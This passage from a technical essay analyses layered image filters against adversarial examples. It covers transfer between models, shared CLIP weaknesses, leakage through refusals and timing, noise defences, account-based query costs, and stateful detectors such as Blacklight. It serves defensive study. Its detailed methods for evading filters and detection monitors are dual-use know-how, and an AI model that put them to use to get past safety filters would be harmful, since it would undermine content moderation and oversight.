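Transfer is weaker if the attacker needs one particular wrong label. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best attack in one group of targeted tests produced the chosen label on ViT for 41.5% of images, and several others did so for less than 6%. These networks distinguish 1,000 classes, so neither the targeted nor the untargeted rates apply directly to filters with only two possible outputs.

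In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks. Two stacked transformer filters could therefore make more similar errors than two convolutional filters.

### Filters that share a base model

Filters may also share weaknesses because their developers started from the same pretrained model. Many vision-language systems use CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers for later stages to use. Huang and colleagues found a single pattern of changes that fools many CLIP encoders on many images while altering no pixel value by more than 12/255. The pattern transferred better as they enlarged the pool of surrogate encoders from 16 to 32 to 64.

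Models that don't contain CLIP can still share its weaknesses. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used one public CLIP model to make patterns that push many images towards a chosen label, without access to the target classifiers or their training data. In tests on 85 models, the highest success rates were 85.1% on ImageNet and 99.4% on CIFAR-10.

Two other papers suggest that the overlap is incomplete. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) made images that fool both CLIP and CLIP-based models that find or outline objects, but the attack first had to reconcile conflicting gradients from these tasks. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) found that ALIGN, a vision-language model with a very different design, recognised some of the adversarial images made for CLIP.

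### Attacks on combined defences

Transfer experiments usually test an image made for one model on another. A stronger attacker designs the image for the whole combination. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences against attackers who knew every component and could use its gradients.

One of these defences, like a filter stack, runs three detectors of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 pictures and rejects a picture if any detector flags it. Fooling the classifier took an average ℓ2 change to the image of 0.11 without detectors and 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to see. Warren He and colleagues also made images to fool one detector at a time and tested them on the other two.

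| Images made for | Fooled Gong's detector | Fooled Metzen's detector | Fooled Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Warren He and colleagues suggest that transfer explains why the combination added so little. That fits Feinman's detector, which missed over 90% of the images made for the others. But Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about half of the images made for the other, and attacks on the combination still succeeded with small changes. Low transfer shows that images made for one filter often fail against another, but images that fool both may still be common and close to the original.

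The second defence required a group of handwritten-digit classifiers to agree. One classifier handled all ten digits, and the others specialised in digits that are easy to confuse. He et al. fooled all the relevant classifiers at once for every test image, at an average distance of 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier.

The third defence, feature squeezing, classifies the original image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours, and rejects the image if the results differ too much. On handwritten digits, fooling this combination took a change 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took a smaller change, 0.60 compared with 0.95 for colour reduction alone. The combination also checks whether the results agree, so it is more than colour reduction with an extra filter, and the searches against the two defences may not have been equally good at finding small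 changes.

These experiments show that small successful changes exist, but they don't measure how many queries an attacker who sees only labels would need to find them. Mahmood and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on a vision transformer paired with a BiT network. Their system picks one at random to answer each query. They didn't require the two to agree because systems that require agreement typically refuse many unaltered images.

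Using full knowledge of both networks, the attack succeeded on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 91.8% of ImageNet images. If the ImageNet figure is the average of the two networks' error rates, at least 83.6% of the images fooled both, so most would get past a system that checked both networks. ImageNet images made for the transformer alone fooled the other network only 26.3% of the time.

The pair did much better against RayS, which uses only the predicted labels and was allowed 10,000 queries per image. The share of images still classified correctly was 66.5 percentage points higher than with a single network on CIFAR-10, and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. A fixed stack might not do as well, because it always gives the same image the same label. Choosing a network at random can give the same image two different labels, which disrupts the binary searches that RayS relies on.

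*ATHENA* (2020) proposes using many varied defences instead of two or three. Each defence is trained on images altered by a different transformation, and a rule such as majority voting combines their predictions. Which transformations work depends on the attack, so a larger and more varied group is more likely to include some that work. The results of He and colleagues suggest that variety alone may not protect such a group, and that it should be tested against attacks designed for the whole group.

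### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

A stack could include a detector that rejects images an attacker has altered. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason to doubt claims of easy detection.

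Suppose a model labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within distance ε. Tramèr shows how to turn this model into a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every version within ε/2:

1. If the model accepts the altered image, use its label.
2. If the model rejects it, search within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the model accepts, and use that image's label.

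The search can always find an image, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered image and the model accepts it. Any other image it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so the model labels it correctly too. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 can be used to build a detector that works up to ε.

The search is far too slow for practical use with a deep network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that resistance to attack seems to be limited more by data than by computing power, so a detector deserves suspicion if its results imply a classifier with record resistance. The results of 12 out of 14 published detectors implied such a classifier. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 changes of up to 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the designers had not tested their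 detectors against attacks adapted to the defence.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for ℓ∞ changes below 4/255, and one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes twice as large.

The same reasoning applies to a stack that only accepts or rejects. Suppose it accepts ordinary good images and rejects every version of an unwanted image within ε. We can then classify an altered image as good if the stack accepts anything within ε/2 of it, and as unwanted otherwise. This rule separates good images from unwanted ones even after either kind is changed by up to ε/2. The argument holds for any number of filters, so using several doesn't avoid the difficulty of building a robust classifier.

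Tramèr leaves open whether slow computation could make classifiers more robust. If it could, impressive detection results would be less suspicious. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a true distance. It also doesn't limit the number of queries an attack needs, since it concerns only whether a successful change exists.

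### Safety filters against visible changes

In November 2026, *VisualJevBench* tested six existing defences on images that had fooled Jev, a model that answers questions about images with probabilities, scores or the position of an object. The two safety filters caught fewer than 9% of these images on average. The four preprocessing methods did better, scoring 17.77% to 28.00%, as reported earlier.

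Unlike in most decision-based attacks, the attacker in this benchmark saw probabilities and other detailed output, which helped keep the search to an average of 7.2 queries per image. The changes were also visible, such as misleading text, arrows or rotation. A filter that looks for unsafe content is unlikely to reject a harmless street scene because an arrow points at the wrong car.

The benchmark tested each defence separately, against attacks that did not adapt to it. If one filter stops 9% of attacks and median filtering stops 28%, the two together would stop between 28% (full overlap) and 37% (no overlap), so most attacks would still succeed. If the two filters worked independently, they would stop 34%.

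### The cost to honest users

Each filter also rejects some good images by mistake. If five filters each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of good images. The table compares this loss of good images with the benefit of stacking in the two cases from the start of this section, where each filter misses 10% of unwanted images.

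| Filters | Unwanted images missed, independent errors | Unwanted images missed, same verdict on half of the images | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 5.0% | 9.6% |

Suppose the gardening site receives 10,000 images a day, of which 100 are unwanted, and its filters share errors as in the third column. Adding a second filter stops between four and five more unwanted images a day and rejects 98 more good ones. Adding another three filters stops one more unwanted image every two days and rejects another 288 good images every day.

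False alarms can overlap too, which lowers the total share of good images rejected. If the five filters always rejected the same good images, that share would stay at 1%. If they gave the same result on half of the good images, it would be about 3%.

An operator could keep total false alarms at 1% by making each filter more lenient, but each filter would then miss more unwanted images. Suppose the filters' scores follow bell curves of equal width for good and unwanted images. With five filters and independent false alarms, each filter may reject only 0.2% of good images, and its miss rate rises from 10% to 23%. If the filters still give the same verdict on half of the unwanted images, the stack misses 11.7%, which is worse than a single filter. If they also give the same verdict on half of the good images, each filter can be slightly stricter and the stack misses 9.3%, barely better than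 a single filter.

Majority voting is another way to reduce false alarms. If the site rejects an image only when at least three of the five filters flag it, the false alarm rate falls from 4.9% to 0.001%, assuming the filters' errors are independent. If the filters share errors, the proportion of unwanted images missed rises only from 5.0% to 5.4%. This looks worthwhile for ordinary uploads, but an attacker would then have to fool only three of the five filters.

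## How much does a refusal reveal?

A refusal that names the responsible filter gives an attacker more information than a bare "reject", but for image filters it probably saves only a modest share of the queries. The saving is far larger when an attacker can solve a problem one part at a time, as with a flaw revealed in home Wi-Fi routers in 2011. Response times can give away the same information even if every refusal is worded the same. Randomizing some answers means an attack needs more queries, but one designed for noisy answers can still succeed.

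### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a stack of K filters checks each image in a fixed order. It could return only "accept" or "reject", identify the first filter that rejected the image, or return a score from every filter. Identifying the first filter allows K + 1 different answers, so each answer carries at most log₂(K + 1) bits.

For three filters, this is two bits instead of the one bit in an accept-or-reject answer, so the minimum number of queries from the counting argument falls by at most half. For three independent flat boundaries, it would fall from the earlier 93,711 to 46,856.

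The gain from naming the filter that refused can be larger where several boundaries meet, because accept-or-reject answers carry much less than one bit there. At a corner of three perpendicular boundaries, the first filter refuses half of all small random steps, the second refuses a quarter, the third refuses an eighth, and the stack accepts the remaining eighth. An answer that names the filter then gives 1.75 bits on average, compared with 0.54 for accept-or-reject.

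| Answer from the stack | Maximum bits, 3 filters | Bits at the corner, 3 filters | Bits at the corner, 10 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| First filter that refused | 2 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Verdict of every filter | 3 | 3 | 10 |

If the attacker sees every verdict, one set of probes at the corner is enough to estimate the normals of all K boundaries.

An attacker who sees the scores and knows each filter's threshold can work out these verdicts. Scores also change with small changes to the image, even far from any boundary. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) ran Square, a score-based attack, on an undefended ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. It succeeded on every ImageNet picture tested, averaging 76.5 queries. In the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, RayS averaged 1,244 queries on the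 same network design with the same limit. The pictures and trained weights may have differed, but a sixteenfold gap is a good reason not to publish scores.

### A PIN in two halves

Wi-Fi Protected Setup lets people connect a device to a home network by entering an eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum of the other seven, so there are 10 million valid PINs. Viehböck (2011) showed in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* that routers checked the PIN in two halves and sent the refusal at a different point in the exchange depending on which half was wrong.

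An attacker could therefore find the first half in at most 10,000 attempts and the three unknown digits of the second half in at most 1,000. The official warning, CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), gives the same total of 11,000. At Viehböck's assumed 1.3 seconds per attempt, trying every possibility takes about four hours instead of 150 days.

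The information limit barely changes. Each attempt has three possible results instead of two, so it gives at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Even if an attacker could ask any question with three possible answers, the minimum would fall only from 24 questions to 15. The actual search became 909 times shorter because guesses at the whole PIN had yielded almost none of the one bit they could. The first such guess has a 1 in 10 million chance of being right and gives 0.0000025 bits on average. A first guess at only the first half gives 0.0015 bits, about 600 times as much.

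### Filters that judge the same pixels

When filters examine the same pixels, a change that gets an image past one filter may cause another to refuse it. An attacker therefore can't work on each filter separately, as they could with the two halves of a PIN, where changing the second half leaves the first half correct.

If two flat boundaries have normals at an angle φ, moving a picture a distance s straight towards one boundary moves it s·cos φ towards the other. At 60°, the picture moves half as far towards the second boundary as towards the first. At 90°, its distance from the second boundary stays the same, and at 120° it moves half as far away from the second as it moves towards the first. Real boundaries curve, so these angles change as the picture moves.

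Even at 90°, where the problem splits into a separate one for each filter, naming the filter that refused saves far less than it did for the PIN. Without that information, an attack that starts from an accepted picture can still work on one boundary at a time, using about K times as many probes as it would against a single filter. Seeing every filter's verdict therefore reduces the number of probes by a factor of about K at most, or 3 for three filters. Seeing only the first refusal saves less, because the attacker doesn't see the verdicts of the later filters.

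Naming the filter in each refusal could still help an attack that zigzags between two filters, as HopSkipJump did in the earlier example. The attack could then tell the two filters' boundary normals apart and add them.

These calculations assume flat boundaries. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested layered safeguards for language models against an attacker who could see which layer had refused, and found the safeguards weaker than their layers suggested.

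### What the response time gives away

Suppose the gardening site runs its three filters in order, they take 20, 30 and 50 milliseconds, and the site stops at the first refusal. A refusal then arrives after 20, 50 or 100 milliseconds, so an attacker can tell which filter refused the image even if the message is always the same.

Network delays add noise to these times, but an attacker can average over repeated uploads of the same picture. Suppose delays vary with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, and the attacker wants to tell a 20-millisecond refusal from a 50-millisecond one. With the midpoint as the cutoff, a single measurement identifies the wrong filter 35% of the time, while an average of 25 measurements is wrong 3% of the time. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) applies a similar midpoint test to databases, where response times reveal matching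 records that a hidden filter has removed from the reply.

Timing can also leak information from a single classifier if its running time depends on the picture. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that creates adversarial examples using processing time alone. It exploits the link between the number of nodes a picture activates in a network and the network's running time. An accept-or-reject answer reveals at most one bit, but that limit doesn't cover what an attacker learns from timing.

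An operator can hide which filter refused by running all three on every picture, but this takes more computing. If the 20-millisecond filter refuses 30% of uploads and the 30-millisecond filter another 10%, stopping at the first refusal takes an average of 71 milliseconds of computing per picture. Running every filter takes 100 milliseconds, or 41% more. Running them at the same time shortens the wait to 50 milliseconds but doesn't reduce the computing.

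An option that takes less computation is to stop early but hold every reply until 100 milliseconds have passed. Members whose pictures pass wait no longer than before, and the others wait up to 80 milliseconds more. *Mirage* (2026) uses the same idea for language models that reuse stored results from earlier requests. Other defences recompute a stored result to hide that it was stored, whereas *Mirage* uses the stored result and delays the reply. In the worst case, users wait as long as they would for the recomputation.

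The delay must be long enough for the slowest image, because a reply that misses the deadline still reveals something about how the image was processed. The delay also works only if outsiders cannot observe the server's workload in some other way.

### What honest users lose

A uniform refusal makes it harder for honest users to correct a problem. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 1% per filter, the gardening site's three filters reject about 294 good pictures every day. A member whose photograph includes a printed plant label could crop it out if told that the advertising filter had rejected the picture. With a uniform refusal, the member has to guess, give up or appeal. If members appeal half of these refusals and each case takes two minutes, staff spend nearly five hours a day on them.

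One compromise is to give the reason for a refusal only after a person has reviewed the appeal, which is far too slow for an attacker whose search needs thousands of answers. A site with many mistaken refusals might reasonably name the filter straight away if that cuts an attacker's queries by only a factor of two or three. There is much less reason to publish scores, because a member can correct a picture without knowing that the advertising filter gave it 0.83.

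### Answers that are sometimes wrong

An operator can also reduce what each answer reveals by making some answers wrong at random. If the system flips an accept-or-reject answer with probability q, the answer carries at most

1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H, the binary entropy, measures how unpredictable the flips are. At q = 0.5, the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, so it carries no information.

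Flips also slow an attack that averages random probes, because wrong answers cancel some of the right ones. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) derives a formula for how accurately such an attack estimates the boundary's normal, which implies that the number of probes needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q)². The table applies both results to the earlier case of a flat boundary in 150,528 dimensions, where the attack's estimate needs a cosine of 0.5 with the normal.

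| Share of answers flipped | Maximum bits per answer | Information limit, queries | Averaged random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 31,000 | 79,000 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 44,000 | 97,000 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 59,000 | 123,000 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 1.1 million | 2.0 million |

Flipping one answer in ten therefore forces the attacker to average over 1.6 times as many queries, while flipping four in ten forces them to average over 25 times as many. But no honest user would accept a filter that is wrong 40% of the time. Even if each filter flipped only 5% of its answers, a stack of three independent filters would refuse 14% of good pictures.

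Random flips also let an attacker get through without searching. If a single filter flips 5% of its refusals, an unaltered unwanted picture takes 20 uploads on average to get through. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p each time, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N, which shrinks with every attempt.

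One test used randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on the label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as the attacker submitted the same picture more often, even with 100 copies in each vote. A version that used the same noise every time kept its accuracy.

### Noise that acts near the boundary

Most noise defences are designed to disrupt attacks without changing the labels of ordinary pictures. Slight pixel noise seldom changes the label of a typical photograph, which lies fairly far from the decision boundary, but it changes the labels of an attack's queries much more often because many of them lie close to the boundary.

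Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that adding small noise to the input hindered eight query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy or speed. Qin and colleagues studied mainly score-based attacks and found that the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is compared with the attacker's probes. Attackers can use larger probes, but these make their estimates less accurate. On ImageNet, the noise also lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked images from 74.9% to 73.0%.

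Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, added noise to the classifier's output scores only when its highest confidence was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, targeted versions of the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump all fell from 100% success to 0% on 100 ImageNet images. The defence lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about one percentage point. With a threshold of 0.1, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 34% of the images.

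Sitawarin and colleagues cited work by Qin's and Aithal's teams as evidence that adding small random noise to inputs "impedes all current attacks". Later results support this for attacks that don't adapt to the noise. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Nguyen, Lao and colleagues ran SignFlip against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Input noise raised the share of pictures classified correctly under attack from 20.5% to 85.5%, and noise in the network's hidden layers raised it to 82.5%. The noise lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by four to six percentage points.

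### An attack that expects noise

Standard attacks are fragile partly because one wrong answer can ruin a binary search. HopSkipJump's search on a full-size image takes 26 queries. If the system flips 5% of its answers, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the 26 answers is wrong, and an early wrong answer sends the search to the wrong half of the line.

PopSkipJump, the attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, adapts HopSkipJump to noisy answers in three ways:

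- It replaces the binary search with a statistical one. After each answer, it updates its estimates of where the boundary lies and how noisy the answers are, then queries the point that should be most informative.
- It uses the estimated noise to calculate how many probes will make the normal as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be without noise.
- It makes its probes much longer, so that more of them land where the answers are reliable. On CIFAR-10 they are about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's recommended probes.

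The next table shows the median distance to the boundary on MNIST, divided by the square root of the number of pixels. The voting version of HopSkipJump makes each query three times and takes the majority answer.

| Answers flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with voting | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

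At 10% noise, voting took 2.3 times as many queries as PopSkipJump, and its adversarial images were still twice as far from the originals. PopSkipJump uses fewer queries because it repeats measurements only where the noise makes it necessary.

The team also tested PopSkipJump on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against published defences that use input noise, random cropping and resizing, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. After the same number of iterations, PopSkipJump got about as close to the original image as HopSkipJump did against an undefended classifier. The team concluded that these defences add almost no robustness.

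That conclusion holds only if the attacker can make many queries. At the highest noise levels, PopSkipJump sometimes needed a million queries for one small picture, so noise could still stop an attacker limited to a few thousand. The experiments did not include full-size photographs, which could require more queries.

The noise defences that look strongest against label-only attacks have not had an equally hard test. Aithal and Li allowed attacks up to 10 billion queries and varied their step sizes, but the attacks still treated every answer as reliable. Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated queries only with score-based attacks. The same caution applies to the earlier result that choosing at random between two networks protected most pictures from RayS.

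### Repeated queries and fixed noise

Repeating a query and averaging the answers works against random noise, but it leaves fewer queries for the search. Nguyen and colleagues tested the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 protected by input noise. Without repetition, the network classified 52.9% of pictures correctly after 1,000 queries. When the attack averaged ten answers at each point, accuracy fell to 35.0% with the same 1,000 queries and to 13.3% with 10,000. Qin and colleagues found diminishing returns from more repetitions, and on ImageNet the NES attack did slightly worse with repetition when limited to 10,000 queries in total.

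A defender can prevent this averaging by giving the same picture the same noise every time. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) rejects a randomised version of its own score-based defence because repeated queries would expose it. *ADS-C* (2026), which protects classifiers from copying, also makes the same changes whenever an input is repeated. The drawback is that wrong answers are repeated too, so a member of the gardening site whose photograph was wrongly refused could never get it accepted by uploading the same file again.

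Fixed noise may also protect less well against other attacks. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating network. Against an attack with full access to the gradient, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove a fixed distortion of the answers. An attacker may still find a way around such a distortion. The defence AAA distorts scores without changing labels. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), adapting the Square attack to a version of AAA raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4% and its average number of queries from 115 to 2,946. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, AAA had no effect on SignFlip, an attack that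 ignores scores.

Fixed noise has another limit when a filter returns only labels. If the noise depends on the exact file, an attacker can get new noise by changing one pixel by a single intensity level, and so can average over near-copies instead of identical copies. If similar pictures receive similar noise, the decision boundary only moves slightly, and the attacker can search along it as before.

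## Can charging for queries and watching them stop an attack?

Penalising refusals and monitoring uploads can make a decision-based attack much more expensive, and in several experiments monitoring stopped every attack tested. Neither measure helps against an attacker who finds a suitable image on a surrogate model and submits it once. Much of the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts, because most penalties apply to the account and not the person behind it.

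### The price of a refusal

A plain query count treats every query alike. On the gardening site, a member who uploads 50 acceptable photographs in an afternoon attracts no attention, while a member with 50 refused uploads might lose their account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measure the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that are flagged. The base cost c₀ applies to every query and covers expenses such as fees and bandwidth. The extra cost c_flagged covers the consequences of a refusal, such as the risk of suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of two social networks that c_flagged is 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀. Even at the lower figure, refusals make up 99.8% of the cost of a HopSkipJump attack.

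They counted a query as flagged if their ImageNet network gave it the label the attacker wanted to avoid, since that network is not a filter. To reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10, HopSkipJump made 953 flagged queries and the Boundary Attack made 3,843. To reach an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, RayS made 244 and HopSkipJump made 1,789.

If the gardening site suspends an account at its 20th flagged query, then with these figures HopSkipJump would need 48 accounts, RayS 13, and the Boundary Attack 193.

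An attack that probes close to a flat boundary can't easily reduce its refusals, because about half of its probes land on the rejected side. The attacker therefore gains about two bits of information per refusal. To gain more per refusal, the attacker would have to predict which probes will succeed, which is what the probes are meant to find out.

Stacking filters increases the number of refusals an attacker receives. At the corner where three perpendicular boundaries meet, the stack refuses seven eighths of small random probes, compared with half at a single filter's boundary. Probing at the corner takes 2.3 times as many queries as probing a single filter and produces 4.1 times as many refusals. Probing each boundary separately triples both numbers. An attacker penalized mainly for refusals would therefore avoid the corner.

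### Attacks that trade refusals for accepted queries

Debenedetti and colleagues also redesigned four attacks to make fewer flagged queries but more accepted ones. Across their tests, the redesign cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The table applies their ImageNet ratios to the original counts and also lists the number of accounts under the 20-refusal rule.

| Attack | Distance | Flagged, original | Accounts | Flagged, redesigned | Accounts | Total queries, redesigned |
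|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 4,975 | 249 | 686 | 35 | 1.7 million |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 1,528 | 77 | 844 | 43 | 520,000 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 953 | 48 | 611 | 31 | 1.1 million |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 244 | 13 | 103 | 6 | 390 |

For RayS the trade is clearly worthwhile. A milder version made about 138 flagged and 77 accepted queries, fewer of each than the original. For HopSkipJump, avoiding 342 flagged queries takes more than a million extra queries, so the redesign is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs over 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio lies within the estimated range of 1,000 to 10,000, so it is unclear whether a real attacker would gain. Milder versions of the ℓ2 attacks needed far fewer extra queries, but none made fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump.

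In theory, the savings could be much larger. For T iterations in d dimensions, Debenedetti and colleagues give an upper bound on flagged queries of order T²/d for the redesigned OPT and T²d for the original Sign-OPT, which differ by a factor of d². Upper bounds can be far from actual counts, though, and the measured difference between these two attacks was a factor of 2.2.

An ordinary upload limit removes much of the benefit of making more accepted queries to get fewer refusals. If the gardening site allowed each account 100 uploads a day, an attacker with 31 accounts would need a year for the redesigned HopSkipJump. The same limit would barely slow the original attack, which makes fewer than 40 queries from each account before the site suspends that account. Limiting uploads and suspending accounts therefore work better together than either does alone.

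### Limits that honest members can live with

A fixed limit on refusals eventually catches honest members too. With three filters that each wrongly refuse 1% of good pictures, a member reaches 20 mistaken refusals after about 670 good uploads. The site could let old refusals expire, or it could judge members by the share of their uploads refused.

The share of pictures refused separates ordinary attacks from honest use very quickly. If refusals are independent, the chance that the three filters refuse at least ten of an honest member's first 20 good pictures is about one in ten billion, while that many refusals is typical for HopSkipJump. The real chance for an honest member is probably higher, because someone whose photograph is refused by mistake may well try it again.

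The redesigned HopSkipJump evades a rule based only on the share of queries refused. Its 611 refusals are about 0.05% of its queries, well below the 3% that an honest member would see. A rule based on the total number of refusals would still catch it.

### Looking for near-copies

An operator can also look for the pattern of queries that an attack produces. Most queries in a decision-based attack are slight variations on one another, while honest users seldom submit hundreds of near-copies of one picture. Stateful detection uses this difference by storing a compact fingerprint of each query and comparing every new query with the stored ones. If the system finds a close match, it acts, for example by refusing the query or suspending the account.

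Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector of this kind for CIFAR-10 in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar numbers even after a small shift or rotation. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the system cancels the account and clears its history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would trigger it.

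The Boundary Attack succeeded every time when aiming for a particular label, but it set off 288 detections on average, so an attacker would have needed about that many accounts for one picture. NES, an attack that estimates the slope from many nearby points, set off 6,377. Both attacks set off one detection for every 51 queries, and the detector could hardly flag them sooner because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

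Comparing the detector with the limit of 20 refusals assumes that the detector works equally well on full-size pictures. Chen and colleagues did not test this, so the last column is only an illustration.

| Attack | Accounts, 20 refusals each | Accounts, 51 similar queries each |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 13 | 7 |
| HopSkipJump | 48 | 35 |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned to avoid refusals | 31 | 22,000 |

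Against the original attacks, counting refusals does slightly better than the neural network. The redesigned attack evades this count by making a million accepted queries, most of which would be near-copies. Debenedetti and colleagues left similarity monitoring out of their measure of cost, so their savings apply only to systems without it.

Cancelling an account also shows the attacker that the last query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits about the detector from each cancelled account. If the system waits to cancel until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, the attacker learns at most 4.4 bits. However, the delay lets attackers make more queries before each cancellation and could halve the number of accounts they need.

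### A history shared by all accounts

Separate histories for each account give an attacker a fresh start with every new one. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compare each query with those from all users. A shared history can contain millions of pictures, so the comparison has to be fast. Blacklight makes its fingerprints as follows:

1. It rounds each pixel value to a coarse scale with steps of 50 intensity levels, which removes most small changes.
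2. It reads the values as one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for full-size photographs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs.
3. It turns each run into a number using a secret value and a one-way hash function, which nobody can practically reverse.
4. It keeps the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.

Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any earlier fingerprint. Because it acts on single queries, it works without identifying who sent them.

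Li and colleagues calculate how often two pictures match. Let N be the number of runs per picture, D the number that differ between the two pictures, S the size of the fingerprint and T the threshold. The probability of a match is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k = T + 1, …, S,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance of getting more than T unchanged runs when drawing S runs at random, and their measurements came close to it.

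With N = 3,053, S = 50 and T = 25, the formula gives a probability of 99.99% for two pictures that differ in a quarter of their runs, 44% for two that differ in half, and about one in 30,000 for two that differ in three quarters. It therefore separates near-copies from unrelated pictures fairly sharply. One in 30,000 would still be too high for comparisons with a million stored pictures, but unrelated photographs usually share hardly any runs.

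Blacklight detected all five tested attacks on all four data sets, with false alarms on less than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures. On ImageNet, it detected HopSkipJump after about seven queries and rejected more than 98% of the attack's queries. The Boundary Attack, which starts with larger changes, took 40 to 50 queries to detect. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

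On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with the older detector by Chen and colleagues, using an attacker who switches to a new account after each detection. The older detector caught fewer than 2% of the queries because it allows about 50 per account, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded. Needing new accounts makes the attack more expensive, but HopSkipJump typically needed only 957 queries, or about 19 accounts. Whether that expense is enough to stop an attacker depends on the price of an account.

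To simulate faster attacks, Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight on only ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. It detected 91% of the shortened HopSkipJump attacks but only 48% of the shortened Boundary Attacks. With 50 queries, it detected 100% and 89%, respectively. A future attack that needs only 50 queries could therefore still be detected.

Detection is weaker when the attacker is allowed to change the picture more. At the usual limit in these tests, which corresponds to a typical change of 13 intensity levels per value, Blacklight detected every HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10. It detected 55% at 38 levels and 40% at 51 levels. Changes this large are easy to see, but a filter for unwanted content still has to catch visibly altered pictures.

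### Telling an attack from a security camera

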